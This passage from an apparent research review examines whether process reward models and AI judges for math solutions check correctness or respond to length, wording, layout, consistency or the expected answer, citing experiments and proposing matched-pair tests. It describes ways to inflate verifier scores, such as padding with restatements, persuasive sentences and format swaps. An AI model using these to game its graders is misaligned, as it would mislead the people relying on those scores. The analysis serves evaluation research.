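Other work confirms that length affects some PRMs' scores but doesn't establish how much. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a study of PRM-guided search, gives examples of equally correct steps that get very different scores, and attributes the differences to training biases such as sensitivity to a step's length in tokens. It also gives examples in which the PRM assigns the low score to a step other than the wrong one.

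Length may raise some verifiers' scores and lower others'. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models that score whole answers to GSM8K problems would rate a correct answer above an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four models did better when the correct answer was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, succeeded 81.2% of the time with concise correct answers and 56.2% with verbose ones. These models do not grade steps, but developers build them from the same kinds of language model as step-level verifiers, and their training has evidently led some to score longer answers higher and others to score them lower.

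### Style edits compared with real errors

Padding was one of eight edits that Tiwari and colleagues made. The full set allows a comparison between edits that should not change a score and edits that should:

| Edit | Qwen: mean change (standard deviation) | Skywork: mean change (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Longer wording | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
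| Shorter wording | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Inserted false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

In the first four rows, the largest average change is 0.04. If verifiers respond to surface features, padding or rewording a sentence should change the score more than a mathematical error does, but for these PRMs it does not.

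Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their experiments that PRMs act as "fluency detectors". The style edits alone do not contradict this, because GPT-4o writes fluently and every reworded version would satisfy a fluency detector too. But the edit that changes the numbers in the question does contradict it. Jeff's work is now 8 miles away instead of 3, and he walks there 7 times a week instead of 5, while the solution still uses the old numbers. A fluency detector would give the solution the same score as before, since its wording is unchanged, yet Qwen's score falls by 0.85. Qwen might only be comparing the numbers in the question with those in the solution, but that is already a check on content.

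The result for the inserted assumption supports the same conclusion for Qwen. In the printed example, the edit adds to a remainder problem the assumption that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20. Qwen's scores fell by 0.78 on average, which means that it caught most of these insertions. But Tiwari and colleagues describe a sharp cluster of solutions whose score dropped by the full 1.0 and another group whose score hardly changed.

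The label fits Skywork better. Its score fell by only 0.15 after a false assumption, but this may be partly because its last score was built to predict success, and an assumption that no later step uses need not stop a solution from reaching the right answer. Skywork's score fell three times as far when numbers were changed, which does make the answer wrong.

The results for unrelated questions are harder to use because the paper reports them inconsistently. In this edit, the solution about Jeff's walk follows a question about the length of a rope. According to the main text and a plot, Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen's scores stay high. But the averages in the table show a larger fall for Qwen. Both versions cannot be right, because with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of Skywork's scores could have fallen by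 0.8. A caption in the appendix also describes Qwen as missing inserted assumptions, which conflicts with the fall of 0.78.

In their lay summary for the published version, Tiwari and colleagues still report both that rewording barely changes the score and that PRMs often accept corrupted reasoning. They base their case for calling PRMs fluency detectors more on what happened when they trained a model to maximize the scores than on these edits.

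An older experiment supports the view that wording contributes little. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) split each step into a sentence of explanation and the calculation that follows it. They trained reward models on different parts of the text and used them to guide Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each next step, Llama proposed five candidates and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Without guidance, it solved 78.5% of GSM8K and 31.2% of MATH.

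| What the reward model reads | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and calculations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Calculations only | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| The newest calculation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| The next explanation, before its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing all the prose made almost no difference. Removing the earlier calculations hurt performance more, which suggests that the reward model used them to check how the new calculation followed. A second base model, Qwen2-7B, showed a similar pattern in most comparisons. The experiment shows that a step-level reward model can work without prose. It is weaker evidence about models that are given prose, which could still learn to prefer certain phrasings along with learning the mathematics.

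### Extra steps and the order of steps

A solution can also get longer by gaining steps, in which case the aggregation rule matters as much as the PRM. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting restatements such as "Let me restate: a is now defined" between the real steps. Their two other changes were to reorder steps that do not depend on each other and to open each step with a phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

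The team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. In half of the solutions, they had the same model put a plausible error near the middle and carry it through to a wrong answer. They reviewed 200 of these altered solutions and found that 98% kept the style of the original. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

They measured the damage in two ways. The inflation rate is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. The correlation loss is

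$$\Delta\rho = \rho(S, Y) - \rho(S', Y)$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scores before and after the change, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, and $Y$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The measures can come apart. If every score rises by the same amount, many solutions may count as inflated while the correlation stays the same. If the scores are only shuffled among the solutions, the correlation falls without any average rise.

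| Verifier | Correlation before | Restatements: loss, inflated | Reordering: loss, inflated | Confidence markers: loss, inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089, 47.6% | 0.035, 21.5% | 0.015, 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093, 38.8% | 0.049, 15.1% | 0.010, 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128, 22.4% | 0.152, 32.8% | 0.011, 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.412 | 0.048, 11.8% | 0.115, 30.2% | 0.020, 9.5% |
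| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059, 1.9% | −0.014, 1.4% | 0.002, 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010, – | 0.014, – | 0.006, – |

Restatements raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in almost half of the solutions. RLHFlow's scores had so little correlation with correctness to begin with that the correlation could not fall much, so its apparent robustness is weak evidence. For Math-Shepherd, inserting neutral filler instead of restatements reduced the correlation by only 0.012, so extra text alone did not cause the larger drop seen with restatements.

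Much of the inflation could come from arithmetic. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores, and an average rises whenever the new steps score above it. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone inserts $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r)$$

Take a wrong solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The PRM has located the error at step 3. The average is 0.575. Four restatements that score 0.9 each raise it to

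$$0.575 + \frac{4}{8}\,(0.9 - 0.575) = 0.7375$$

which is a rise of 28%. A correct solution with an average of 0.72 would now lose to the padded wrong one. The minimum is still 0.2, and the product of the scores falls from 0.049 to 0.032.

The formula also explains why restatements affect short solutions more. When a solution has fewer steps, restatements make up a larger share of it, $m/(k+m)$. Qwen's correlation loss from restatements was 0.108 on the short GSM8K solutions, compared with 0.089 overall.

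A true but pointless restatement placed after an error should score low and pull the average down if the PRM marks every prefix containing an error as wrong, but it should score high if the PRM scores each new step mostly on its own. On average, restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's score by only 0.027, though the scores of 22.4% of the solutions rose by more than a tenth.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, provide separate evidence that PRMs accept redundant steps. They had GPT-4o alter correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce eight kinds of flaw, including unnecessary steps. Human annotators scored 80.2 on a composite measure of detecting unnecessary steps, compared with 49.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 50.4 for the 72-billion-parameter version. By the definition of an error used here, PRMs are right to accept a step that is true and follows from earlier ones. But accepting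 such steps makes it easy to raise a solution's average step score by padding it.

So the 47.6% describes Qwen's PRM when scores are averaged, a rule its developers did not recommend. They got better results with the minimum or the product. Shihab and colleagues used the average for every PRM, which makes the models comparable but leaves open how much of the effect would remain under each model's usual rule.

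Another limit is that their labels count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, so the correlation measures how well a PRM ranks whole solutions and not which step received the low score. A PRM could keep giving the low score to the step with the error after every restatement and still show a large correlation loss, as the worked example suggests.

Reordering is a cleaner test of the PRMs themselves, since it leaves the number of steps unchanged. In one example, one step computes *a* = 6, another independently computes *b* = 4, and a third adds them. Swapping the first two steps doesn't change the mathematics. Yet reordering caused the largest losses for Math-Shepherd (0.152) and Skywork (0.115). Both PRMs predict success from a partial solution, so they may have learned how scores usually change over the course of a solution as well as what each step contains.

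However, reordering made some solutions invalid. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions without knowing which change each one contained. They judged the reasoning still valid in 96.4% of the solutions with restatements, 98.9% of those with confidence markers and 88.7% of the reordered ones. If 11.3% of all reorderings were invalid, that would be about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions, but the team removed only 313 for any reason. A few hundred faulty reorderings probably stayed in, and a verifier should mark those down.

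The changes barely affected the prompted Llama model, although it is small and its correlation with correctness started out lower than that of most PRMs. It produced one verdict for each whole solution, so it had no step scores to average.

Prompted models can also have biases related to position. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K. It was too strict overall, and more so with later steps, with a correlation of −0.25 between a step's position and the rating error. It also passed computation steps 14.6 percentage points less often than the human labellers. Because these are natural steps, the cause might be their difficulty rather than their position. When the team told the model about its strictness and had it grade new steps, the gap between its pass rate and the human one shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9. The feedback moved the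 model's threshold for passing a step but did not make it better at telling sound steps from unsound ones when both counted equally.

### Confident wording

Confidence markers, words like "Obviously" at the start of a step, had the smallest effect on nearly every PRM that Shihab and colleagues tested. They reduced the correlation with correctness by at most 0.020. They raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in 13.9% of the solutions, less than a third of the rate for restatements.

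PRMBench comes closer to testing whether a confident tone can hide an error. It has one category of false statements made with high confidence and another of ordinary false statements. If confidence misled verifiers, they should do worse on the confident ones.

| Verifier | Ordinary false step | Confident false step |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 71.8 | 78.5 |
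| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 68.2 | 75.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 67.4 | 66.9 |

Most PRMs did as well or better on confident errors than on ordinary ones. The Qwen PRMs scored five to seven points higher, and the average over all 14 PRMs was 64.2 for confident errors against 61.5 for ordinary ones. The comparison is loose because the two categories contain different errors. The first error comes at step 11.4 on average in the confident category and at step 8.0 in the ordinary one. The confident errors GPT-4o wrote may also be more blatant. Still, the results give no sign that a confident tone makes a wrong step harder to detect.

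Persuasive wording affects the grades of prompted judges somewhat more when they grade whole solutions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added a persuasive sentence to wrong solutions and had 14 models grade them from 0 to 5. One sentence claimed that a mathematics expert had validated the response. Another said that the method matched reasoning the judge had previously supported. This appeal to consistency worked best. In the main comparison of four judges on six sets of problems, it raised the average score in 22 of 24 cases, by an average of 3.55% in those 22. The largest rise was 8.0%, from 3.88 to 4.19, for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model.

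For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the same appeal raised the average score for wrong solutions to MATH problems from 3.48 to 3.59. The starting score was already about 70% of full marks, so the appeal accounts for very little of the undeserved credit. An appeal to pity lowered this judge's scores on all six sets.

An explanation's argument may mislead a judge more than its tone does. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept an image, a question and an answer fixed and varied only the accompanying explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Support for a specific answer is content, even when it is misleading, so this result is only partial evidence that judges respond to surface features.

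### Layout

There is very little direct evidence on layout. No published experiment appears to have changed only the LaTeX, headings or step numbering of a solution and then measured a PRM's step scores or a critique model's verdicts. ProcessBench cannot provide this evidence because its team divided all the solutions into paragraphs in a uniform way.

The nearest test concerns reward models that compare whole answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in the mathematics items of RewardBench, a popular benchmark, the correct solution always put its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always gave it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats without changing the answers, a reward model's accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%. A model that relied on format alone would have preferred the wrong solution almost every time after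 the swap, so format was only one influence. Paraphrasing lowered one conventionally trained reward model's accuracy by only 4.9 points in the benchmark's reasoning category, which also includes code, while the other edits, some of them deliberately adversarial, lowered it by 21.9 points.

PRMs have had less opportunity to learn this shortcut. In data such as PRM800K, the same model writes both right and wrong steps in the same format, often within the same solution, so the format does not predict the label. That is a reason to expect a weaker effect, but a PRM trained on only one format may behave unpredictably on another. Layout can also change the score from a PRM that is not biased toward any format. If an extra blank line splits a step in two, the average or product of the step scores can change even though the words are the same.

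## The case that verifiers track consistency or the expected answer

A verifier that ignores length, wording and layout might still track whether the steps are consistent with each other, or whether the solution is leading to the expected answer, rather than check whether each step is right. Both properties usually accompany correctness, so such a verifier would often be right.

### Changing or removing the question

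The main evidence on consistency comes from Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They changed what a reward model reads and measured how much its score changed. They tested two sizes of Skywork's PRM, and a PRM and an outcome model from RLHFlow. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and GaoKao-2023-En, a set of Chinese university entrance questions in English. They used only the PRM's score for the final step, so the experiments test what affects the score of a whole solution, not whether the PRM finds the wrong step.

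Xu and colleagues found that deleting the question changed the scores least. Replacing it with an unrelated question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them more still, especially on GSM8K. Cutting steps from the solution also had large effects, and the largest came from leaving only the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues found the same order for the three question edits in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model Xu and colleagues did not test.

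Xu and colleagues also used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions for the Skywork PRMs, and a Llama-3.2 model with 1 billion parameters wrote them for the RLHFlow models. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math:

| What the reward model reads | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | RLHFlow PRM, N = 8 | RLHFlow outcome model, N = 8 |
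|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Unrelated question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement over a single solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution's coherence without verifying that it follows from the question.

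### What a checker can do without the question

The small effect of deleting the question is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a solution usually repeats the question's numbers. For example, the step "8 boxes of 12 pens make 96 pens" contains two of the three numbers needed to work out how many pens are left. If the next step were "96 − 15 = 84", a reader could find the mistake without seeing the question. Deleting the question hides misreadings, such as subtracting 12 pens when the shop sold 15. A verifier that checked every step carefully would therefore do almost as well on most solutions without the question.

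The RLHFlow results fit this explanation. Deleting the question lowered those models' scores by two or three points, compared with less than half a point for the Skywork PRMs. A 1-billion-parameter model probably misreads questions more often than a mathematics model seven times its size, so the question would be more useful for checking the smaller model's work. Xu and colleagues did not separate misreadings from other errors, which would have tested this directly.

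A sound verifier should also react strongly when the numbers in the question change, since the solution no longer answers it. The results with unrelated questions show that these models use the question when they have it. If they ignored it, swapping it would have done no more harm than deleting it. Instead, the swap led the RLHFlow models to choose solutions that were worse than those obtained with no selection at all.

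One result does favour the consistency account. Verifier scores moved less when the question was replaced with an unrelated one than when its numbers were changed. An unrelated question makes the solution at least as wrong, so a verifier that checked the steps against the question should penalize it at least as heavily. A verifier that matches numbers would show the observed pattern. If the question describes the same walk to work but gives 8 miles where the solution uses 3, the conflict is easy to detect, whereas a question about the length of a rope contains no walking distance to conflict with the solution.

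The effects of cutting steps are harder to interpret. The second half of a solution contains its answer, so any verifier has less information when that half is removed. The large change when only the answer remains is some evidence that the PRMs don't work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's, since they could still do that with the answer alone. But the PRMs were trained on worked solutions, so their scores for a bare answer may not mean much.

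Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a mechanism for number matching inside four small language models. They took short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", put a wrong number in either the sum or the conclusion, and traced which parts of the model determined whether it called the solution valid. All four models relied heavily on attention heads that respond to whether the two numbers match, which the team named consistency heads. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions in the text.

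The models check the solution in their middle layers but compute the sum mostly in later ones, so the check happens before they have fully computed the result. If both numbers are 16, the heads have no mismatch to detect. When the team fed information from the later layers back into the earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

The experiment tested four prompted models, each with at most 3.8 billion parameters, on single-digit sums. It shows that a language model can judge arithmetic by matching numbers. One of the four belongs to the Qwen2.5-Math family from which Alibaba built its PRMs, but the experiment does not show that the PRMs kept this mechanism after training on step labels, or that larger models rely on it.

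### How rollout labels teach a PRM to forecast success

The expected answer can influence a PRM through its training labels. Suppose a language model completes the pens solution eight times after the wrong step "That leaves 84 pens". Two completions divide 84 by 3 and answer 28. The other six redo the subtraction, get 81 and reach the correct answer, 27. The soft label for the wrong step is 6/8, or 0.75, and the hard label is 1.

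A correct first step in an Olympiad problem gets a soft label of only 0.125 if the same model solves the problem once in eight attempts. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would accurately predict the chance of success. But it would score the wrong step about pens far above the correct Olympiad step, so its scores would be misleading about which step is wrong.

Hard labels reduce the second problem but make the first one worse. If a completion succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

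$$P(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^8$$

A wrong step from which the model recovers a quarter of the time is labeled "correct" 90% of the time. A correct step from which it succeeds a tenth of the time is labeled "wrong" 43% of the time. A stronger model reduces the number of correct steps labeled "wrong", but it also recovers from more errors, so more wrong steps are labeled "correct". *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, notes that rollouts remove the human annotator but leave the labels "anchored to the final target".

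Zhang and colleagues measured the consequences by training PRMs on different labels. The rollout and judge versions used the same 860,000 solutions, so only the labels differed:

| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench errors located | Correct OlympiadBench solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judging model | 65.3 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
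| Humans (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The PRM trained on rollouts rejected 59% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, as one would expect if it had learned to give low scores when success is unlikely. On GSM8K, its F1 was the best of the three, at 74.0. On easy problems, correct steps nearly always lead to the right answer, so the chance of success is a better guide to correctness.

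Zhang and colleagues stress that the order reverses between the two tests, with rollouts best at selecting answers and worst at locating errors. The evidence that rollouts are best at selecting answers is weak, because the three best-of-8 results differ by only a point and all are below majority voting, which scores 66.2. The three methods differ much more in locating errors.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where PRMs gave their lowest score. For Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM, it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell at random in an eight-step solution, the figure would be 12.5%. They take this as a sign that the PRMs have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome.

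Even a perfectly trained PRM would show this pattern if its labels came from rollouts. In the example, the label is 0.75 after the wrong subtraction, because recovery is still likely, and drops to nearly 0 once the solution gives 28 as its answer. The lowest score falls on step 3, although the error is in step 2. But the pattern alone does not prove that a PRM scores only the answer. A PRM that scores whole prefixes could also give its lowest score at the end, if it assigned a higher probability to an early error as the solution went on.

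To reduce the noise in rollout labels, Zhang and colleagues developed a consensus filter that keeps a solution only if the judging model and the rollouts agree on the location of the error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on them located errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter cannot remove a solution whose error both the judge and the rollouts miss, but it removes cases like the pens example when the judge detects the bad subtraction. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72-billion-parameter version were trained on filtered data.

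### Right answers reached by faulty steps

Solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step are the natural test of whether a PRM depends on the expected answer. They are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, 52% of the right-answer solutions from the harder Omni-MATH set contain an error, compared with 4% of those from GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues found that every open PRM they tested, apart from their own two releases, located the error in fewer than 50% of these solutions on average. Math-Shepherd averaged 14%. They conclude that most PRMs often fail to flag flawed reasoning when the answer is right.

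A low figure could also mean that a PRM is bad at locating errors whatever the answer is. Comparing the two kinds of wrong solution separates these explanations. The figures below are averages over MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Those for wrong answers can be calculated from the published results for all solutions with errors:

| PRM | Error located, right final answer | Error located, wrong final answer |
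|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on human labels (PRM800K) | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 18.0% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 67.9% | 69.4% |

The PRMs in the first two rows were trained from the same language model. The one trained on rollout labels was less than half as likely to locate an error when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. For the one trained on human labels, whether the answer was right made almost no difference. It also made little difference for the two released Qwen PRMs, so the expected answer explains very little of their success on ProcessBench. The first two PRMs' training sets differ in their solutions as well as their labels, but the result is what we would expect from the bias in rollout labels.

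In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in university-level science, mathematics and engineering. They collected model responses to 2,500 questions, and human annotators found that 17% had a right answer but a flawed derivation. One flawed derivation uses the circumference formula, 2πr, to calculate the area of a circle of radius 2 and gets 4π, which is also the correct area.

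Their benchmark has 2,530 solutions labelled by 18 experts. The verifiers receive the reference answer and judge the derivation as a whole, so the test does not measure whether they can locate a step. The table gives their accuracy on the final answer, their accuracy on whether the answer and derivation are both right, and the share of flawed derivations with right answers that they caught:

| Verifier | Final answer | Answer and derivation | Flawed derivations caught |
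|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% | – |

All five check the final answer about equally well, but they differ much more in how well they check the derivation. CompassVerifier's 4.7% is expected, since its developers built it to compare answers with a reference, and it shows that checking the answer reveals little about the steps.

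The 45.9% for GPT-OSS-120B is near half partly because of how Wang and colleagues selected the solutions. They ran the model eight times on each candidate solution and kept only those on which its verdicts disagreed, which removed the flawed derivations it always caught and those it always missed. They did not report the last column for GPT-5 or Gemini, but the small gap between those models' two accuracies suggests that a right answer misled them much less often.

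Some developers deliberately give the expected answer priority. In *PRISM* (2026), a verifier marks every step and then judges the final answer. The solution scores below 0.3 if the verifier judges the answer wrong and at least 0.5 if it judges the answer right, regardless of how it marked the steps. This may be sensible for choosing answers, but a high score from such a system is no evidence that the reasoning is sound.

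Whole-answer reward models can also favour responses that reach the right answer by a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden hints to the answer. Among the mathematics responses that reward models accepted, the share with correct answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share that did not depend on a hint. This has little bearing on step scores, because a model can copy an answer from a hint and still write valid steps to justify it.

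### Looking inside a PRM

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to find out why it helps ordinary mathematics models but not reasoning models, which write long passages of trial, doubt and correction before they answer. They had each model generate five continuations at every step and kept the one the PRM scored highest. This raised DeepSeekMath-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 36% to 48%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 74% to 73%.

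Reasoning models had less to gain from selection. Qwen3-8B solved 75% of MATH500 problems at least once in four attempts, only a point more than with a single attempt. DeepSeekMath-7B rose from 36% with one attempt to 53% with four. Limited room for improvement can explain why the PRM did not help Qwen3-8B, but not why it made the model's results worse on all three benchmarks. The paper's summary also leaves out an exception, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which improved from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench.

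Dontsov and colleagues then tried to predict the PRM's score from the activity in each of its 28 layers, using a linear model. For text from ordinary models, early layers gave almost no information about the score. For text from reasoning models, the second layer explained more than 60% of the variation in the score. Early layers tend to represent simple properties of text, so they infer that the PRM scores reasoning models' output by superficial features.

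They identified those features by training sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into thousands of separate patterns that people can try to interpret. In layer 15, they found 50 patterns that were reliably more active on text from reasoning models. Ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of a mathematical argument. The other 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters.

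The 80% figure favours the surface account less strongly than it seems to. The team selected patterns that distinguish two kinds of text with conspicuously different formats, so the search would find formatting patterns whether or not the PRM used them in its scores. Showing that the PRM uses them would require switching the patterns off and measuring how the scores change, which the team did not do. The selected patterns are also only 50 of the 32,768 in that layer, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the PRM's activity concerns formatting in general.

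A different explanation is that the Qwen PRM, which learned to mark the first error in finished solutions, may give low scores to false starts that would have led somewhere useful. Reasoning models often write down a wrong idea and then correct it, so the PRM would then favour continuations that avoid exploration. Dontsov and colleagues did not test this.

### Separating consistency from style

The clearest evidence that verifiers don't respond only to surface style is still that their scores change when only the numbers in the question change. Experiments by Ma and colleagues support the same conclusion, since earlier calculations mattered more than prose.

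Style also does not easily explain the difference between rollout and human labels. The PRM trained on human labels did not have the same difficulty finding errors in solutions that reach the right answer. It should have if the difficulty arose because those solutions read more smoothly and verifiers reward fluency.

Other findings fit both accounts. A solution is still fluent and consistent without its question, so neither account predicts much change in its score. A flawed derivation with a right answer may pass because it reads well or because the answer matches. Only the formatting patterns inside the Qwen PRM support the style account alone, and no experiment has yet linked them to the model's scores.

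None of this evidence distinguishes a verifier that checks consistency from one that finds the wrong step. Both should react when the question's numbers change, and both need the earlier calculations. They differ when a step is wrong but no number conflicts with it, or when a change elsewhere makes an unchanged step wrong. The table of right and wrong final answers shows that the Qwen PRMs can locate errors even when the final answer is right, but many of those errors may still conflict with something earlier in the solution, so the table does not settle the question either.

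## Testing with matched pairs of solutions (counterfactual twins)

The three accounts are hard to separate with ordinary benchmarks because correctness, style and the final answer vary together in natural solutions. Suppose 80% of correct steps are polished but only 20% of wrong ones are, and a verifier scores every polished step 0.8 and every plain one 0.4, whatever the step claims. Its scores will average 0.72 on correct steps and 0.48 on wrong ones, so on a benchmark it will appear to detect errors.

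A counterfactual twin avoids this problem because it is a copy of a solution that differs from the original in one controlled respect. If a PRM scores the two versions differently, the controlled change must have caused the difference. Prompted models can give different verdicts on the same text, so they need several runs on each version.

### Three twins of the pens solution

In the pens problem, the shop sells 15 of its 96 pens, and the correct solution goes from 96 to 81 to 27.

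An error twin changes "That leaves 81 pens" to "That leaves 84 pens" and carries the mistake forward, so each shelf gets 28. Otherwise, the next line would still divide 81 by 3, and a verifier that only compares steps with each other could detect the mismatch between 84 and 81.

A style twin keeps the 81 and changes the wording, for example to "It is therefore clear that the number of pens remaining is 81." The new wording must not add information. "Taking away the 15 sold leaves 81" would be a poor twin because it adds the 15, which a reader needs to check the subtraction. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, accepts a reworded copy only if it shares enough words with the original and keeps all of its numbers. This rule would reject a copy that omits the 81, but it wouldn't reject one for adding the 15.

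A question twin changes the problem but keeps the solution the same. For example, if a shop starts with 96 pens, the step "That leaves 84 pens" is correct when the shop sells 12 and wrong when it sells 15. Because the solution is identical in both cases, its length, wording, layout and internal consistency cannot explain a difference in score.

The pens example has a small flaw here. The number 12 also occurs in "8 boxes of 12 pens", so a verifier that merely looks for the question's numbers in the solution would find all of them when the shop sold 12, but not when it sold 15. Pairing both questions with both solutions fixes this:

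| Solution | Shop sold 15 | Shop sold 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 81, 27 | Right | Wrong |
| 96, 84, 28 | Wrong | Right |

Each question now has one correct and one incorrect solution, and each solution is correct for only one of the questions. A verifier that only matches numbers would score the right-hand column higher in both rows, while one that does the subtraction would score a different column higher in each row.

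The accounts make different predictions about the three twins:

| What the verifier responds to | Error twin (81 becomes 84) | Style twin | Question twin (12 sold becomes 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong step | Step 2 falls | No change | Step 2 falls |
| Surface features | No change | Score changes | No change |
| Internal consistency | No change | No change | No change |
| The expected answer | Step 3 falls | No change | Step 3 falls |

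When a PRM trained on rollout labels gives step 2 a low score, it may still only be predicting that the final answer will be wrong. To rule this out, the test needs an error that doesn't affect the answer, such as a side remark that 15 pens is a quarter of the stock when it is less than a sixth. The solution still reaches 27 with this error in it.

### Measuring correctness and polish together

Combining the error twin with the style twin gives four versions of the same step. The scores below are invented:

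| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wrong | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The effect of correctness is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of polish is the average difference between the columns:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{(0.80 - 0.35) + (0.86 - 0.55)}{2} = 0.38$$

$$\text{polish} = \frac{(0.86 - 0.80) + (0.55 - 0.35)}{2} = 0.13$$

Correctness affects the score about three times as much as polish does. Polish adds 0.13 on average, but it adds 0.20 to a wrong step and only 0.06 to a correct one. If the verifier accepts every step that scores above 0.5, it will reject the wrong step in plain wording and accept it in polished wording.

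Part of the difference between 0.20 and 0.06 is because a score of 0.80 has little room to rise. PRMs compute their scores from a difference between two logits, so it is fairer to compare the changes on that scale, using $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$ for a score $r$. On this scale, polish adds 0.82 to the wrong step and 0.43 to the correct one, so the wrong step gains about twice as much instead of three times as much.

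*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated the probability that it had written a given answer. Making the answer wrong changed the estimate much more than adding a formatting prefix did, even though the task was only to identify the author. The model judged whole answers, so this is only indirect evidence about step scores.

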